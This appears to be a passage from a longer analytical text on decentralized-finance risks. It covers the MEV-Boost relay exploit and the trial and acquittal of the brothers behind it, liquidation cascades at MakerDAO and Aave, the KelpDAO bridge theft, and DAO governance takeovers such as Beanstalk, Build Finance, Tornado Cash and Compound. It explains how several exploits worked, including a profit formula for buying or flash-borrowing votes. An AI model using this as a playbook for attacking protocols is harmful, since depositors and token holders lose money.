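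They also needed to see the bots' private transactions in time to use them. Their validator signed an invalid block summary. The relay, which withholds a block's contents until it receives a signed summary, checked the signature but not the summary, so it released the contents.

A validator that signs one block and then publishes another usually has to race the relay, which has a head start in publishing the original. But the invalid summary also caused other computers on the network to reject the relay's version, so the brothers' version had no competition.

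Ethereum penalizes a validator for signing two conflicting blocks, and the brothers paid that penalty, but it was too small to be a real deterrent. A validator's whole deposit was then 32 ether, worth less than $60,000, or about 0.3% of what they took. The penalty was the same however much a dishonest validator could gain from replacing a block.

### Repairing the relay

Nobody described the incident in public for more than six and a half hours. Less than four hours after the first public description, Flashbots released a patch that makes relays reveal a block's contents only after they have successfully published the block.

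While investigating, the relay operators found a related weakness. A validator could request a block near the end of its turn, see the contents and never publish them. Relays responded by refusing requests made more than two seconds into a validator's turn. Some honest validators then missed their turns because they were far from the relay or had waited for better offers, so the operators extended the limit to three seconds. A relay cannot tell honest late requests from dishonest ones, so any limit strict enough to stop the abuse also blocks some honest validators.

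The repairs also affected the wider network. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* reports five patches in the days after the trade. The patches, ordinary network delays and validators' own timing strategies together led to a short period of instability on 6 April, when the network discarded more blocks than usual.

On 21 April, the person behind the trade emailed the developers about a similar weakness. In *Disclosure*, Robert Miller confirms from relay records that nobody had used it. In return for the details, the sender asked to be called "low-carb crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". The same person had exploited one flaw for millions of dollars and then helped fix another, which makes it hard to sort participants in these markets into attackers and defenders.

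### The trial

In May 2024, prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, in the first federal prosecution over this kind of trade. The trial took three weeks, and jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. ForkLog reported that jurors had repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "misleading", and Blockworks reported that one juror said afterwards that the case "was just too complicated".

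Both sides largely agreed on what the brothers had done but disagreed over whether it counted as deception. Prosecutors called it a "bait and switch", while the defense compared it to stealing a base in baseball, a surprise move that the rules allow.

After the mistrial, the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them. DL News reports that much of the hearing concerned whether a bait order amounts to a promise. Prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by replacing purchases with sales, and had deceived the relay with the invalid signature. A defense lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that a pending order contains no promise about its final place in the block. When Clarke asked whether Ethereum's penalty worked like a rule against what the brothers did, Looby said it was only a "disincentive".

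The prosecutors' best evidence of a rule was MEV-Boost's written specification, which stated that the software was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks. The bots' owners' testimony that they would not have let their programs trade if they had known what would happen was weaker evidence, because most people who lose a trade could say the same, including the users whose orders these bots sandwiched.

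*Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*, from the crypto industry lobbying group Coin Center, opposed the idea that a validator commits fraud by departing from the behavior expected of an honest validator in Ethereum's design. Coin Center warned that a conviction would discourage people from taking part in networks like Ethereum.

### Why the judge acquitted

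On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers on all counts. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement capable of influencing the recipient's decision. The summary contained false entries, but the relay released the block without checking them. Chowdhary reports that Clarke found the entries "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

This fits the technical record. The false entries helped the brothers by causing other computers to reject the relay's version of the block. But those computers were not deceived, because they correctly identified the block as invalid.

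Clarke also found no misrepresentation in the trades themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters story, the judge noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost but held that this was not enough for fraud. The money laundering charge failed too, because it depended on the money being the proceeds of fraud.

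Under this reasoning, carelessly written software leaves its users with less legal protection as well as less technical protection. If a program checks a false statement and catches it, the trick fails, but if the program ignores the statement, the falsehood is not material and the person who made it has not committed wire fraud. The wire fraud law applies only when a program reads the statement and acts on it, as Ostium's contracts did with forged price reports. Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal on wire fraud in the Mango case is consistent with this.

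The ruling is narrower than "code is law", the slogan that whatever a program permits is allowed. Clarke wrote that the question was whether the trial evidence, read in the government's favor, could support these particular convictions, not whether the conduct was "right or moral" or broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. The result might have been different if the relay had checked the entries and wrongly accepted them, or if MEV-Boost's participants had agreed to terms of use.

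It also does not bind other judges, and no higher court is likely to review it. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had already convicted him, so an appeals court can restore that verdict without a new trial.

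### The odds for a bot that copies

A bot that acts on other people's visible transactions can do well for a long time without understanding them. Suppose it gains g when a transaction is what it seems and loses ℓ when the transaction is a trap. If t is the share of traps, its average result is

(1 − t) · g − t · ℓ

which is positive only if

t < g / (g + ℓ)

With a typical gain of $50 and $1 million at risk, the bot loses money on average if more than about one transaction in 20,000 is a trap. Its owner can't easily tell whether the rate is lower than that. If one transaction in 10,000 were a trap, a bot would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trades without hitting one. It would have earned $500,000 by then, but the next trap would cost it $1 million.

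The calculation also overstates how well the bot does, because it assumes that traps arrive at random. The person who sets a trap chooses the target and the size of the bait, and can study the bot's past trades on the ledger to learn what it responds to. A bot with a long record of success leaves more trades to study.

The owner can reduce the danger by limiting how much the bot stakes on one trade. With a limit of $10,000, the bot breaks even when about one trade in 200 is a trap. But the bot then misses part of the profit from the largest opportunities, and a competitor without a limit can outbid it for them.

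Better judgment would help in some cases. An AI agent might ask why anyone would offer to buy a large amount at any price, while a sandwich bot's rules don't cover that question. But people do make such offers by mistake. The bidding war of November 2018 began with what was probably a mistyped price, and the bot that treated it as a genuine opportunity was right. An agent that refused every unusually good offer it couldn't explain would avoid the traps but also miss much of the profit that makes copying worthwhile.

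## Automatic liquidations and losses that spread

When many lenders liquidate loans backed by the same asset, the forced sales can lower its price enough to put more loans at risk. Losses can also spread when protocols accept each other's tokens, or when depositors withdraw before anyone knows who has lost money.

### When one forced sale causes the next

Aave and many other lenders decide when to liquidate by calculating a health factor for each borrower:

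health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

The liquidation threshold is the maximum debt allowed, as a share of the collateral's value. Once the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan. In the earlier example of 120 dollar coins borrowed against two tokens, with a threshold of 75%, the health factor is 200 × 0.75 / 120 = 1.25 when the token's price is 100. It reaches 1 when the price falls to 80.

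Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and 10,000 dollar coins, and three lenders have each made one loan against 10 tokens. The debts are 720, 630 and 540 coins, so the health factors reach 1 at token prices of 96, 84 and 72 coins. A trader then sells 3 tokens to the pool. For simplicity, liquidation bots sell all the collateral to this pool and nobody else buys.

| Sale | Coins received | Price afterwards |
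|---|---|---|
| Trader's 3 tokens | 291 | 94.26 |
| First borrower's 10 tokens | 859 | 78.31 |
| Second borrower's 10 tokens | 719 | 66.10 |
| Third borrower's 10 tokens | 611 | 56.53 |

The sales turn a 6% fall in the token's price into a 43% fall. Each sale raises enough to cover the debt behind it, so no lender loses money, but the borrowers and everyone else who holds the token are worse off. A lender that waited while the others sold would get less for the same collateral, because the first sale brings in 859 coins and the third only 611.

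In general, selling q tokens to a pool that holds x tokens multiplies the price by (x / (x + q))². If this takes the price below the level at which the next loan becomes unsafe, the chain of liquidations continues, which is more likely when those levels are close together. EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026) describes a cluster of such levels. On 4 December 2026, bots liquidated three Aave positions within two hours, involving 31,636 ether worth about $44.7 million. Another three positions held 209,651 ether, almost seven times as much, and would become unsafe at prices between $1,388.20 and $1,395.67. Ether was then trading at $1,417.40, about 2% higher.

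Lenders can leave more room for price falls by keeping the borrowing limit well below the liquidation threshold. For someone who borrows the maximum, the price can fall by

1 − borrowing limit / liquidation threshold

before liquidation begins. But customers want to borrow more, and a lender that refuses may lose them to a competitor. Wright (2026), in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*, reports a proposal to raise Aave's limit on two bitcoin-backed tokens to 81%, which would shrink this cushion from 6.4% to 4.7%. Less than three months later, bitcoin fell 14% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026).

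### MakerDAO's auctions of March 2020

Liquidation also depends on bots buying the collateral. On 12 March 2020, as markets fell worldwide at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, let people borrow its stablecoin, Dai, against ether worth at least 150% of the debt. Thousands of these loans became unsafe.

MakerDAO auctioned the collateral, and bots bid for it in Dai. Suppose a borrower owed $100 against ether worth $150. In a normal auction, bots would compete and the winner would pay $113, enough to cover the debt and a 13% penalty. The borrower would get back the remaining ether, worth up to $37. If only one bot bid, it could offer nothing and take all the ether. The borrower would get nothing back, and MakerDAO would be left with $100 of bad debt.

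In more than a third of roughly 4,000 auctions, the winners paid nothing, and together they received about $8.3 million of ether. The crash that made the loans unsafe also filled Ethereum with urgent transactions, and fees rose sharply. Many bots had offered fees that were now too low, so their bids waited in the mempool. Others had run out of Dai, which had become scarce because borrowers were buying it to repay their loans. An auction could end ten minutes after the last bid, and a few bots that paid high enough fees faced no competition.

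MakerDAO covered most of its loss by creating and selling about 21,000 new voting tokens for 5.3 million Dai, so the cost fell on existing token holders. It also extended the time for competing bids from ten minutes to six hours. This gave slow bots a chance to bid, but it tied up bidders' money for longer while the price of ether was moving.

A 2021 redesign reversed the auction, so the asking price now starts above the market price and falls until a bot accepts it. The sale then takes effect immediately, so a bot can pay with a flash loan and resell the ether in one atomic transaction, without its own stock of Dai. If the price falls too far or the auction lasts too long, bidding stops until someone restarts the auction. The auction no longer prices collateral as worthless just because no competing bids arrive, but a sale still requires at least one bot's transaction to get through.

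### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

The largest wave of crypto liquidations on record followed US President Donald Trump's threat to impose an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Data firms counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours. Most involved perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price with borrowed money.

The total combines liquidations on venues with different rules. Centralized exchanges such as Binance and Bybit matched the trades and held the collateral on their own systems. About $10 billion came from Hyperliquid, a futures exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Its share is probably overstated, because Hyperliquid publishes every liquidation and some centralized exchanges publish only part of theirs. DeFi lenders accounted for much less. Aave liquidated around $180 million of collateral, about 1% of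 the total, and reported no bad debt.

Binance made matters worse for its customers by valuing their collateral at prices from its own market. The stablecoin USDe fell to about 65 cents there while trading close to a dollar in large DeFi pools, so customers who had pledged USDe faced liquidation over a price that existed almost nowhere else. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to holders of USDe and two other tokens.

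Aave's oracle priced USDe the same as another dollar stablecoin, so USDe's fall on Binance did not trigger liquidations on Aave. This worked because USDe still had assets behind it. If those assets had disappeared, Aave would have kept lending against a nearly worthless token as if it still had its full value.

Some futures exchanges also closed profitable positions when the losing side ran out of collateral. This keeps an exchange solvent, since it can't pay winners with money it failed to collect from losers. But a trader may hold a profitable bet on one exchange to offset a losing one elsewhere. Once the exchange closes the profitable bet, the trader has to sell the other or accept the risk of holding it alone. An exchange that limits its own losses this way can therefore cause sales on other exchanges.

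### A bridge with one verifier

The KelpDAO theft of April 2026 shows losses spreading through claims on the same asset, with little help from falling prices. KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, puts them to work with validators and other services that pay interest, and gives depositors a token called rsETH. People used rsETH on about 20 blockchains besides Ethereum. To move tokens to one of these, a bridge locked them in a contract on Ethereum and created the same number of copies on the other blockchain. It relied on one invariant:

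rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ rsETH copies on all other blockchains

KelpDAO's bridge received messages through LayerZero, a system for communication between blockchains. Each application on LayerZero chooses how many independent verifiers must confirm a message. KelpDAO required only one, which the company LayerZero Labs ran.

On 18 April, this verifier confirmed a transfer from the Unichain blockchain that never happened. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, and had 223 left. Rekt's *KelpDao* notes that only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain at the time, so a comparison with the supply there would have exposed the forgery. KelpDAO froze the recipient's account in time to block a second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH.

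LayerZero (2026) explains in its final report that attackers had broken into two of its own servers, which the verifier used to read Unichain, and had overloaded servers run by an outside provider. The verifier then relied on the servers that still responded, and it signed a false message with its genuine key. Switching to whichever servers respond is sensible during an ordinary outage, but here it left the verifier with only compromised sources. The security firms LayerZero hired, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, agree with TRM Labs that North Korea was responsible.

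### How the loss reached Aave

Galaxy Research (2026) points out that selling all the stolen rsETH would have crashed its price. The attacker could get more by borrowing against the tokens on Aave, because its oracle gave every token the same price, up to a limit on total deposits. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records that the attacker pledged 89,567 rsETH, valued at $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, almost all in ether. The attacker also borrowed about $40 million from two other lenders, Compound and Euler.

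Aave froze rsETH within an hour and a half of the theft, too late to stop the loans. According to the timeline in *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), the attacker finished taking the largest, about 52,440 ether, eight minutes after the bridge released the tokens.

The attacker's health factors, calculated with the price of rsETH from before the theft, stayed between 1.01 and 1.03, so the loans did not count as unsafe under Aave's rules. After KelpDAO recovered some tokens, the bridge had 40,373 rsETH to back 152,577 copies on other blockchains, a shortfall of 112,204. KelpDAO had to decide who would bear the shortfall, and Aave's advisers modeled two possibilities.

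| | All rsETH holders share the loss | Only holders on other blockchains bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of affected rsETH | 15.12% | 73.54% |
| Estimated bad debt at Aave | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Largest part of the bad debt | Ethereum, $91.8 million | Arbitrum, $88.4 million |

The same total loss of collateral can produce different amounts of bad debt, depending on how it is spread among borrowers, because each borrower absorbs the first part of their own loss. Suppose ten borrowers each owe 93 coins against collateral worth 100, and the collateral loses 150 coins in total. If the loss is spread evenly, each borrower's collateral falls to 85, which is 8 less than the debt, and the lender's bad debt is 80. If two borrowers bear the whole loss, their collateral falls to 25 each, which is 68 less than the debt, and the lender's bad debt is 136.

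These estimates of possible losses changed quickly. After Arbitrum froze some of the stolen ether, an update posted under *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* lowered them to $62.4 million and $162.5 million, assuming that KelpDAO would get the money back. Other companies then agreed to help fund the shortfall.

Aave's lending terms made the damage larger, though Aave stressed that its contracts had worked as designed and called the theft an external event. In January it had raised the limit on borrowing ether against rsETH from 72% to 93% of the collateral's value, while two competitors, SparkLend and Fluid, allowed 72% and about 75%. At 72%, the collateral would still have been worth more than the debt after a 15% fall in rsETH. The lower limit would not have prevented bad debt if rsETH on other blockchains had fallen by 74%.

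The higher limit suited traders who deposited rsETH, borrowed ether, used it to buy more rsETH and repeated the process. With a borrowing limit λ, a trader can build a position worth up to 1 / (1 − λ) times their own money, which is 3.6 times at 72% and 14.3 times at 93%. On 20 April, Galaxy Research found 27 rsETH-backed positions in Aave's main Ethereum market, which together owed $1.16 billion in ether. The three largest owed about 48% of that debt. Seventeen positions, with $818 million of debt, had health factors below 1.05, so a fall of less than 5% in rsETH against ether would have made all of them unsafe.

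### The rush to withdraw

Aave's depositors shared a pool, and those who left first could take out everything they were owed. Suppose a pool owes its depositors 1,000 coins and is expected to lose 15. Each depositor loses 1.5% if everyone stays, but if half the coins are withdrawn first, the remaining depositors lose 3%. Even a depositor who thinks the loss is small therefore has a reason to leave before the others.

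A pool can pay out only money it hasn't lent. Within hours, Aave had lent all the ether it held, so depositors had to wait for someone to repay a loan or make a new deposit. A participant in the discussion under *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* observed that bots could watch for each repayment and withdraw immediately, while ordinary depositors could not.

The shortage then spread to assets unrelated to rsETH. Aave's main stablecoin pools ran out of idle money, which restricted withdrawals of about $5.1 billion. Some people who couldn't withdraw borrowed other coins against their deposits instead, which left less for everyone else. Rekt quotes an executive at the lender Spark who saw about $300 million of such borrowing in a day.

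An empty pool also makes liquidation harder. When the pool has no ether, a bot that repays a loan gets a claim on the pool instead of ether and has to wait. Aave's advisers calculated how a fall in the price of ether would affect borrowers in the main Ethereum market who had pledged ether and borrowed stablecoins or other unrelated assets.

| Fall in ether's price | Debt entering liquidation | Estimated bad debt |
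|---|---|---|
| 20% | $53 million | $0.2 million |
| 30% | $217 million | $2.9 million |
| 40% | $605 million | $24.3 million |
| 50% | $940 million | $100.8 million |

The calculation fixes the price fall in advance, so it leaves out any further fall that the forced sales would cause.

Aave normally charges much higher interest when a pool is almost empty, to get borrowers to repay. This time it cut the rate, which fell on several blockchains from between 8.5% and 10.5% to 3%. Galaxy Research explains that high rates would have pushed traders with large borrowed positions to repay, freeing money for depositors. Aave had reason to fear a wave of forced sales, and low rates protected those traders from being forced out, but depositors had to wait longer for their money.

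Some depositors complained on Aave's forum that they had never used rsETH and should not pay for it. Another user replied that anyone who lends through a shared pool takes on the risk of whatever collateral the pool accepts. The pool did work that way, but few small depositors probably followed the January vote or knew how KelpDAO had set up its bridge.

### Who was responsible for the single verifier

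LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published a day after the theft, blamed KelpDAO for relying on one verifier against LayerZero's advice. It also claimed "zero contagion" to other applications, which was accurate only in the sense that the attackers forged no messages for other LayerZero applications. The stolen rsETH had already caused losses at lenders.

KelpDAO responded in May that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that the attackers had broken into LayerZero's servers. KelpDAO published messages in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the single-verifier setup, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. It also cited data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts used one verifier. According to Unchained, KelpDAO also claimed that the two teams had reviewed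 the setup in eight meetings and that LayerZero had raised no serious concern.

LayerZero countered that KelpDAO had started with more than one verifier and then "manually downgraded". LayerZero wrote in its final report that KelpDAO had previously required two. An independent researcher known as Banteg could not prove which setup KelpDAO had used first, but found that LayerZero's default was the same single-verifier setup LayerZero had criticized. The security firm OpenZeppelin also notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers, while the default was one.

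These accounts are partly compatible, since KelpDAO may have reduced the number of verifiers with the approval of LayerZero's staff. The attack needed both a single verifier and servers that gave it false data. A second, independent verifier would probably have rejected the forged message, and even a single verifier would not have signed it if its servers had supplied accurate data. KelpDAO was responsible for protecting its reserve, even if the weak setting was popular. But the 47% figure is strong evidence against LayerZero's suggestion that KelpDAO had made an unusual choice. On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) conceded that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It now refuses to be the only verifier.

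### Shared dependencies, similar bots and panic

The bad debt came almost entirely from shared dependencies. Aave relied on rsETH, the copies of rsETH relied on the bridge, and the bridge relied on one verifier. Even if every depositor had stayed calm, Aave would still have held loans backed by tokens with too little ether behind them. Aave's reviewers had studied the token's price history, but a token's price can be steady even when one forged message could empty its reserve.

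Bots reacting alike played a smaller part in April 2026 than in October 2025. Traders had built many similar positions, and a lower rsETH price could have led bots to liquidate most of them together. This had not happened by 20 April, partly because Aave's oracle still used the old price. MakerDAO had the opposite problem in 2020, when too few bots managed to bid. But many of the missing bidders failed for the same reasons, low fees and a lack of Dai, so MakerDAO's large number of bots protected it less than it seemed to.

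Withdrawals spread the disruption far more than the bad debt did. About $8.45 billion left Aave in two days, 37 to 68 times the estimated bad debt. Some of it came from well-informed people with large sums. Rekt identifies three withdrawals totaling over $1.2 billion, and Marc Zeller, a prominent figure in Aave's governance, publicly told ether depositors to "withdraw now, ask questions later". Leaving early was the safest choice for anyone who could, so "panic" is a misleading word for the withdrawals. The ledger doesn't show how many were people's own decisions and how many were made by bots following an owner's instructions.

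Fear better explains withdrawals from protocols with little or no exposure. Galaxy Research found significant outflows from Morpho, Sky and JupLend, and estimated that deposits across DeFi, including Aave, fell by about $13 billion in two days. Some of that drop may reflect lower token prices. Many companies also paused their bridges as a precaution. The timeline lists 34 affected protocols and marks only six as exposed to rsETH. One of the others, Frax, already required three verifiers. Pausing was an easy way for each company to limit its risk, but users saw one service after another stop working and had little way to tell whether a service had lost money or was just being careful.

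Separate pools can contain the direct losses. Morpho, which keeps its lending markets apart, disclosed only about $1 million of exposure to rsETH, in two markets, but its depositors still withdrew money. Even in normal times, a depositor in a small, separate pool depends on fewer borrowers and may have to wait longer to withdraw. Aave's advisers have since moved toward stricter limits on collateral. *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (Basis Desk, November 2026) reported that LlamaRisk had proposed freezing rsETH and several other tokens in Aave's main market, where they backed $1.03 billion of debt.

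## Buying or borrowing votes to take control

Aave's token holders approved the higher borrowing limit that later enlarged its losses from the KelpDAO theft. In many protocols, whoever has enough votes can also replace the code, create new tokens or spend the treasury. Anyone can buy voting tokens on an exchange, so an attacker with enough of them can take a protocol's money without finding a coding error or distorting a price.

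### How a vote becomes an action

A DAO usually hands out its first voting tokens to early users, developers and investors. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, describe how most votes proceed:

1. Someone who holds a minimum number of tokens submits a proposal, including the instructions that the DAO's contract will carry out.
2. After a delay, the contract takes a snapshot, a record of how many votes each account has. Tokens that people buy later don't count.
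3. Voting opens, usually for several days. Many DAOs count only tokens that their holders have already delegated, either to a representative or to themselves.
4. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes.
5. The approved proposal waits in a timelock, if there is one. Code then executes it, or in some DAOs a trusted group does.

At Compound, the snapshot comes about 44 hours after the proposal and the timelock lasts 48 hours, according to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues. Members often debate a proposal on a forum first, but the contract does not require this.

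### When control pays

Taking control is profitable when a proposal can seize more than the votes cost. If G is the value it can seize, N the number of votes needed, b the average price the attacker pays per token, s the average price on resale and c the fees and interest, the condition is

G > N · (b − s) + c

Suppose a DAO holds 1,000,000 dollar coins in its treasury. It has issued 10 million tokens, which trade at 1 coin each, so the tokens are worth ten times the treasury. But holders usually vote only 5% of the tokens, or 500,000, so 600,000 votes are enough to win. An attacker buys that many from a pool of 3 million tokens and 3 million coins. Buying a fifth of the pool's tokens pushes the average price up to 1.25 coins, for a total of 750,000. After stealing the treasury, the attacker sells the tokens for 0.10 coins each, or 60,000 in all. The votes therefore cost 690,000 coins, which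 leaves the attacker with a profit of 310,000.

Borrowing tokens is much cheaper than buying them because the borrower returns the same number of tokens, whatever happens to their price. The term N · (b − s) disappears, leaving only fees and interest.

| How the attacker gets 600,000 votes | Net cost in coins | Profit in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them and resells after the price collapses | 690,000 | 310,000 |
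| Borrows them for a week at 10% a year | 1,151 | 998,849 |
| Borrows them in a flash loan at 0.09% | 540 | 999,460 |

The weekly loan also requires collateral, which the borrower gets back. A flash loan works only if the attacker can acquire the votes, use them and execute the proposal in a single transaction.

An attacker may not find enough tokens to take control. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs in March 2024 and found only two where the tokens readily available on Uniswap exceeded the usual number of votes. They did not count centralized exchanges, which may hold many more.

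Neglected projects are the easiest targets. In September 2026, someone spent $20,200 on the voting tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June. According to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the resulting vote gave the buyer control of contracts holding $9.5 million, 470 times what the tokens cost. The attacker moved $1.8 million out before network operators intervened. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a short summary of a press report, describes a more extreme case, in which votes that cost about $951 led to a loss of roughly $8.5 million.

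### Beanstalk's one-transaction majority

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin called Bean and gave votes to people who deposited assets with it. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority execute a proposal immediately if it had been submitted at least 24 hours earlier.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker whose proposal had already completed the required waiting period borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans and deposited the money. The deposit gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes, enough to pass the proposal. The attacker passed it, took the assets and repaid the loans in a single transaction. At the 0.09% fee that Aave charged for flash loans in 2020, borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000. The attacker made a profit of about $76 million.

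The 24-hour wait gave little protection because the attacker needed no votes until it ended. Anyone who checked the distribution of votes during that time would have seen nothing unusual. The proposal's text didn't reveal the attack either, since it described a donation to Ukraine. Wango and colleagues add that the proposal's code was not yet on the blockchain, so no one could read it there.

The danger of using flash loans to influence governance votes was publicly known before the Beanstalk exploit. In October 2020, BProtocol used a flash loan to speed one of its proposals through MakerDAO's vote, and MakerDAO then added safeguards. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the development team, calls the flaw "previously-unknown", which may be true of Beanstalk's own code.

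CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million. Beanstalk Farms reported a theft of about $77 million, which excluded Beanstalk's own tokens. Bean, which had traded near $1, fell to about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022). The team offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest. Under Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-73*, later votes took place off the blockchain, and a multisig (a wallet whose payments several people must approve) carried out the results. This closed the attacker's route, but depositors now had to trust the people who held the keys.

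### The vote that Build Finance missed

Build Finance was a small DAO that funded other crypto projects. By early 2022, its team had published few updates for months, and members were complaining about it. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) describes the takeover that followed.

On 9 February, a moderator noticed a proposal that would let one account create tokens at will, and urged members to vote against it. It failed, so the proposer moved the tokens to another account and tried again. This time, the bot that announced proposals in the group's chat did not announce the new proposal, which passed on 10 February. Web3 is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"* claims that the attacker had disabled the alerts, while The Block reports only that the bot missed the proposal.

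The two votes came a day apart and differed mainly in whether members knew about them. *Who Controls a DAO?* (2022) puts the turnout at about 5,000 of the 130,000 tokens originally issued, or 4%.

Besides taking the treasury, the attacker used their new control to create 1.1 million tokens and sell them to pools on Balancer and Uniswap. In a pool that holds amounts x and y of two assets and follows the rule x · y = k, someone who adds n tokens to the x already there receives a fraction n / (x + n) of the other asset. Even if one such pool had held all 130,000 original tokens, selling 1.1 million to it would have taken 89% of the other asset. People who had put money in these pools lost it, and they may never have heard of the vote that gave the attacker control.

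The attacker also took other tokens from the treasury, bringing the total to about $470,000. The core team contacted the attacker but reported little interest in talking and less in returning the money. *Who Controls a DAO?* raises the possibility that this was not fraud, because the token holders had elected a new manager under their own rules. That argument is hard to dismiss if the DAO has no rules beyond its code. However, a company director who won an election and emptied the accounts would still have broken a duty to the shareholders.

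### A Tornado Cash proposal that changed after approval

Tornado Cash mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. In May 2023, an attacker took control of its DAO without first acquiring a majority of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, legitimate one, and the members approved it. But the proposal's contract contained an extra function that let the attacker replace its code after the vote. According to OpenZeppelin (2023), the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes and complete control.

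Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* points out that the code that ran was not the code members had voted for. A longer timelock would therefore have given reviewers more time to read the wrong version. The DAO could have recorded a fingerprint of the code at the time of the vote and refused to run anything else, but this check would not have caught a change in another contract that the approved code relied on.

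Estimates of the loss vary because the attacker took mainly TORN, the DAO's own voting token. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, values the 483,000 stolen tokens at $2.17 million, or $4.50 each. TORN then fell by more than 36%. OpenZeppelin puts the amount stolen at about $750,000, and Fortune (2023) at more than $1 million. A treasury of the DAO's own tokens is a less attractive target, since taking control tends to destroy part of its value.

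The attacker then proposed to give control back. The members had little choice but to trust this proposal, even though the attacker's first one had deceived them. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) records 517,000 votes in favor and none against. OpenZeppelin suggests that the attacker may have wanted to sell the tokens more than to run the DAO.

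### Compound's disputed majority

In 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's DAO to invest some of its COMP tokens in a vault they had created. In May they asked for 92,000 COMP. Their second attempt, on 15 July, failed by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). Nine days later they submitted a third, Proposal 289, for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

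The opposition had grown by about 55,000 votes and the support by more than 560,000. Alextnetto.eth and colleagues think the group used its middle attempt to find out how many votes its opponents could gather. Only 57 addresses took part in the final vote, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

Critics called the proposal an attack. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, had traced 325,000 COMP, equal to almost half the votes in favor, from the exchange Bybit to new accounts. He argued that the group was trying to take funds against the will of all the other delegates. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) also quotes the trading firm Wintermute, which warned that Compound could vote for a withdrawal but would have to rely on the Golden Boys to carry it out. Alextnetto.eth and colleagues found that the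 group could also choose who voted with the invested tokens, which would have given it about 1.1 million votes, far more than the opposition had just assembled.

Humpy rejected the phrase "steal funds" and described the plan as an investment with strict limits on its managers. According to the proposal's text on Tally, the investment would last a year and Compound's own timelock would control when the group could invest or withdraw. The group had bought its tokens on the open market, met the quorum and won a majority, as a shareholder might. Its opponents had also cast less than 7% of all COMP, so they could not easily claim to speak for everyone either. The Block also quotes a post on X by Ogle, whom Humpy had named as one of the group's key holders. Ogle had not known about the vote but, based on dealings the year before, described the group as "self-serving but good actors".

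One reason to trust large holders is that damaging the protocol would lower the value of their own tokens, but they could still profit by taking enough from it. Suppose the supporters owned all the COMP they voted with and kept the 499,000 tokens. They would have 73% more COMP, and would come out ahead unless its price fell by more than 42%. It fell by nearly 7% in the day around the vote. Their holdings therefore gave them little reason not to steal the tokens, though this doesn't show that they planned to.

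Compound had no quick way to stop the transfer. A delegate submitted a counterproposal an hour after the result, but voting on it could not start for about 44 hours, and Proposal 289 could take effect after 48. The same delays had held up Compound's repair in 2021.

The two sides settled instead. Humpy cancelled the proposal, and in return Compound's growth team promised a program that, according to The Defiant, would pay 30% of current and future reserves to people who lock up COMP. The money never moved, so it is unknown whether the Golden Boys would have returned it. Under Compound's rules, the majority was legitimate, and a group that won by less than 4 percentage points could receive $24 million and, with it, the votes to win again. Whatever Humpy intended, that power was enough to extract a concession. A similar conflict at Balancer in 2022, where Humpy had at times controlled more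 than half the votes, also ended in a negotiated agreement.

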